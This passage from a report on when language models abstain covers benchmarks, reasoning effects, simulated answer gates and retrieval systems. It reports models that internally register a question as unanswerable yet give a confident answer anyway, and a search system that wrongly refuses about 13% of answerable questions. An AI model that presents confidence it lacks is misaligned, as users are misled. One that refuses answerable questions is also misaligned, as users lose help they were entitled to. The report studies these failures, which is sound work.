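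The two kinds of label suit different purposes. Labels from the training text help a developer see which missing answers the model might give if its recall improved. A user needs the model to abstain whenever it cannot produce a fact, but the benchmark counts abstaining as a mistake if the training text contained the fact.

### Reasoning and the final answer

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unstated weight when the dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

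Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent a problem as having no solution but fail to abstain.

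Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding definite, correct answers causes the decline. Gao and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the model they rewarded only for correct answers stopped abstaining altogether. A prompt that describes when a model should not answer can partly reverse the decline. When Kirichenko and colleagues used one, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more, without many more wrongful refusals.

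Most of these questions lack details or rest on false assumptions, so they are a poor test of whether a model abstains on facts missing from its parameters. The closest test is a set of questions about recent events, on which more accurate models tended to abstain less.

The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience vary widely, but we can't tell from them whether the decline persists without matching versions that had no reasoning training.

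### A simulated gate

A system can leave the model unchanged and decide for each question whether the model should answer. Aijaz and colleagues simulated such a *router* using answers they had already collected. The table shows results for Gemma-4-12B in Arabic.

| Policy | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 8.5 | 90.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
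| Think, then answer | 11.9 | 87.8 | 0.3 | 1,006 |
| Gate, then answer | 6.9 | 1.6 | 91.5 | 0 |
| Gate, then think | 6.8 | 1.7 | 91.5 | 57 |
| Gate, then answer, with ideal search for the rest | 87.3 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 0 |

The gate reduces wrong answers from 90.3% to 1.6%, while correct answers fall only from 8.5% to 6.9%. But it checks one sampled answer and proceeds only if it is correct. A deployed system cannot make this check without already having the correct answer, so the figures are a best case.

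A system that could make this check would not need the second step, because it could give the first answer whenever it was correct. That would produce 8.5% correct answers and no wrong ones. The simulation gives a fresh answer instead, so it measures how often a correct answer is followed by another correct one, which is about 81% of the time.

A gate based on a probe would do much worse. The invented detector in the previous section passed 85% of the questions a model could answer and 15% of the others, which is roughly what Gemma-4-12B's probe could achieve with its AUC of 0.92. With that detector, the system would answer 7.2% of the questions correctly and 13.5% incorrectly. This is a large improvement on 90.3% wrong, but there would still be nearly two wrong answers for every correct one.

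### Abstaining, searching or thinking longer

Thinking raised Gemma-4-12B's share of correct answers by 3.4 percentage points and made it abstain even less often. The model also reasoned longer where reasoning helped least, averaging 1,062 tokens for unknown Arabic facts and 561 for known ones. gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 and 210, but Qwen3.6-35B showed no such difference. Unusually long reasoning about a simple factual question may therefore indicate that the model doesn't know the answer, and a system could use it as a cue to stop and search.

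Longer thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded, so a system could limit reasoning and then search or abstain if the model is still uncertain.

Search can supply missing facts, but the 87.3% in the table is another best case. Aijaz and colleagues assumed that search always finds the sentence they based the question on, and that the model answers correctly whenever that sentence is sufficient. Under these assumptions, the system could search for every question, answer about 88% correctly and give no wrong answers. In this simulation, the gate avoids only 8.5% of the searches and introduces some wrong answers. It would avoid far more searches in a field where the model can answer most questions correctly without them.

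Kusuma and colleagues tested a real search system that retrieves the ten most similar passages from Pythia's own training text and answers only if a trained classifier labels one of them sufficient. Of the answers it gave, 62.8% were correct, compared with 30.3% for Pythia alone. It correctly answered 54.9% of the answerable questions, up from 31.3% for Pythia alone.

Searching also led the system to refuse questions it should have answered. The published figures imply that it refused about 1,950 test questions, although only 594 were unanswerable. It therefore wrongly refused at least 1,350 questions whose answers were in the training text, or about 13% of all answerable questions. Part of the problem was that the system failed to find the right passage. When the researchers supplied a passage they knew was relevant, the score combining the two measures rose from 58.6 to 68.3.

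The system should abstain when no document can help. Kusuma and colleagues also tested the search system on 930 questions that people cannot answer either, and it declined 87.6% of them. For a question such as which emoji the Unicode Consortium will approve in 2040, a failed search is evidence that the model should not guess.
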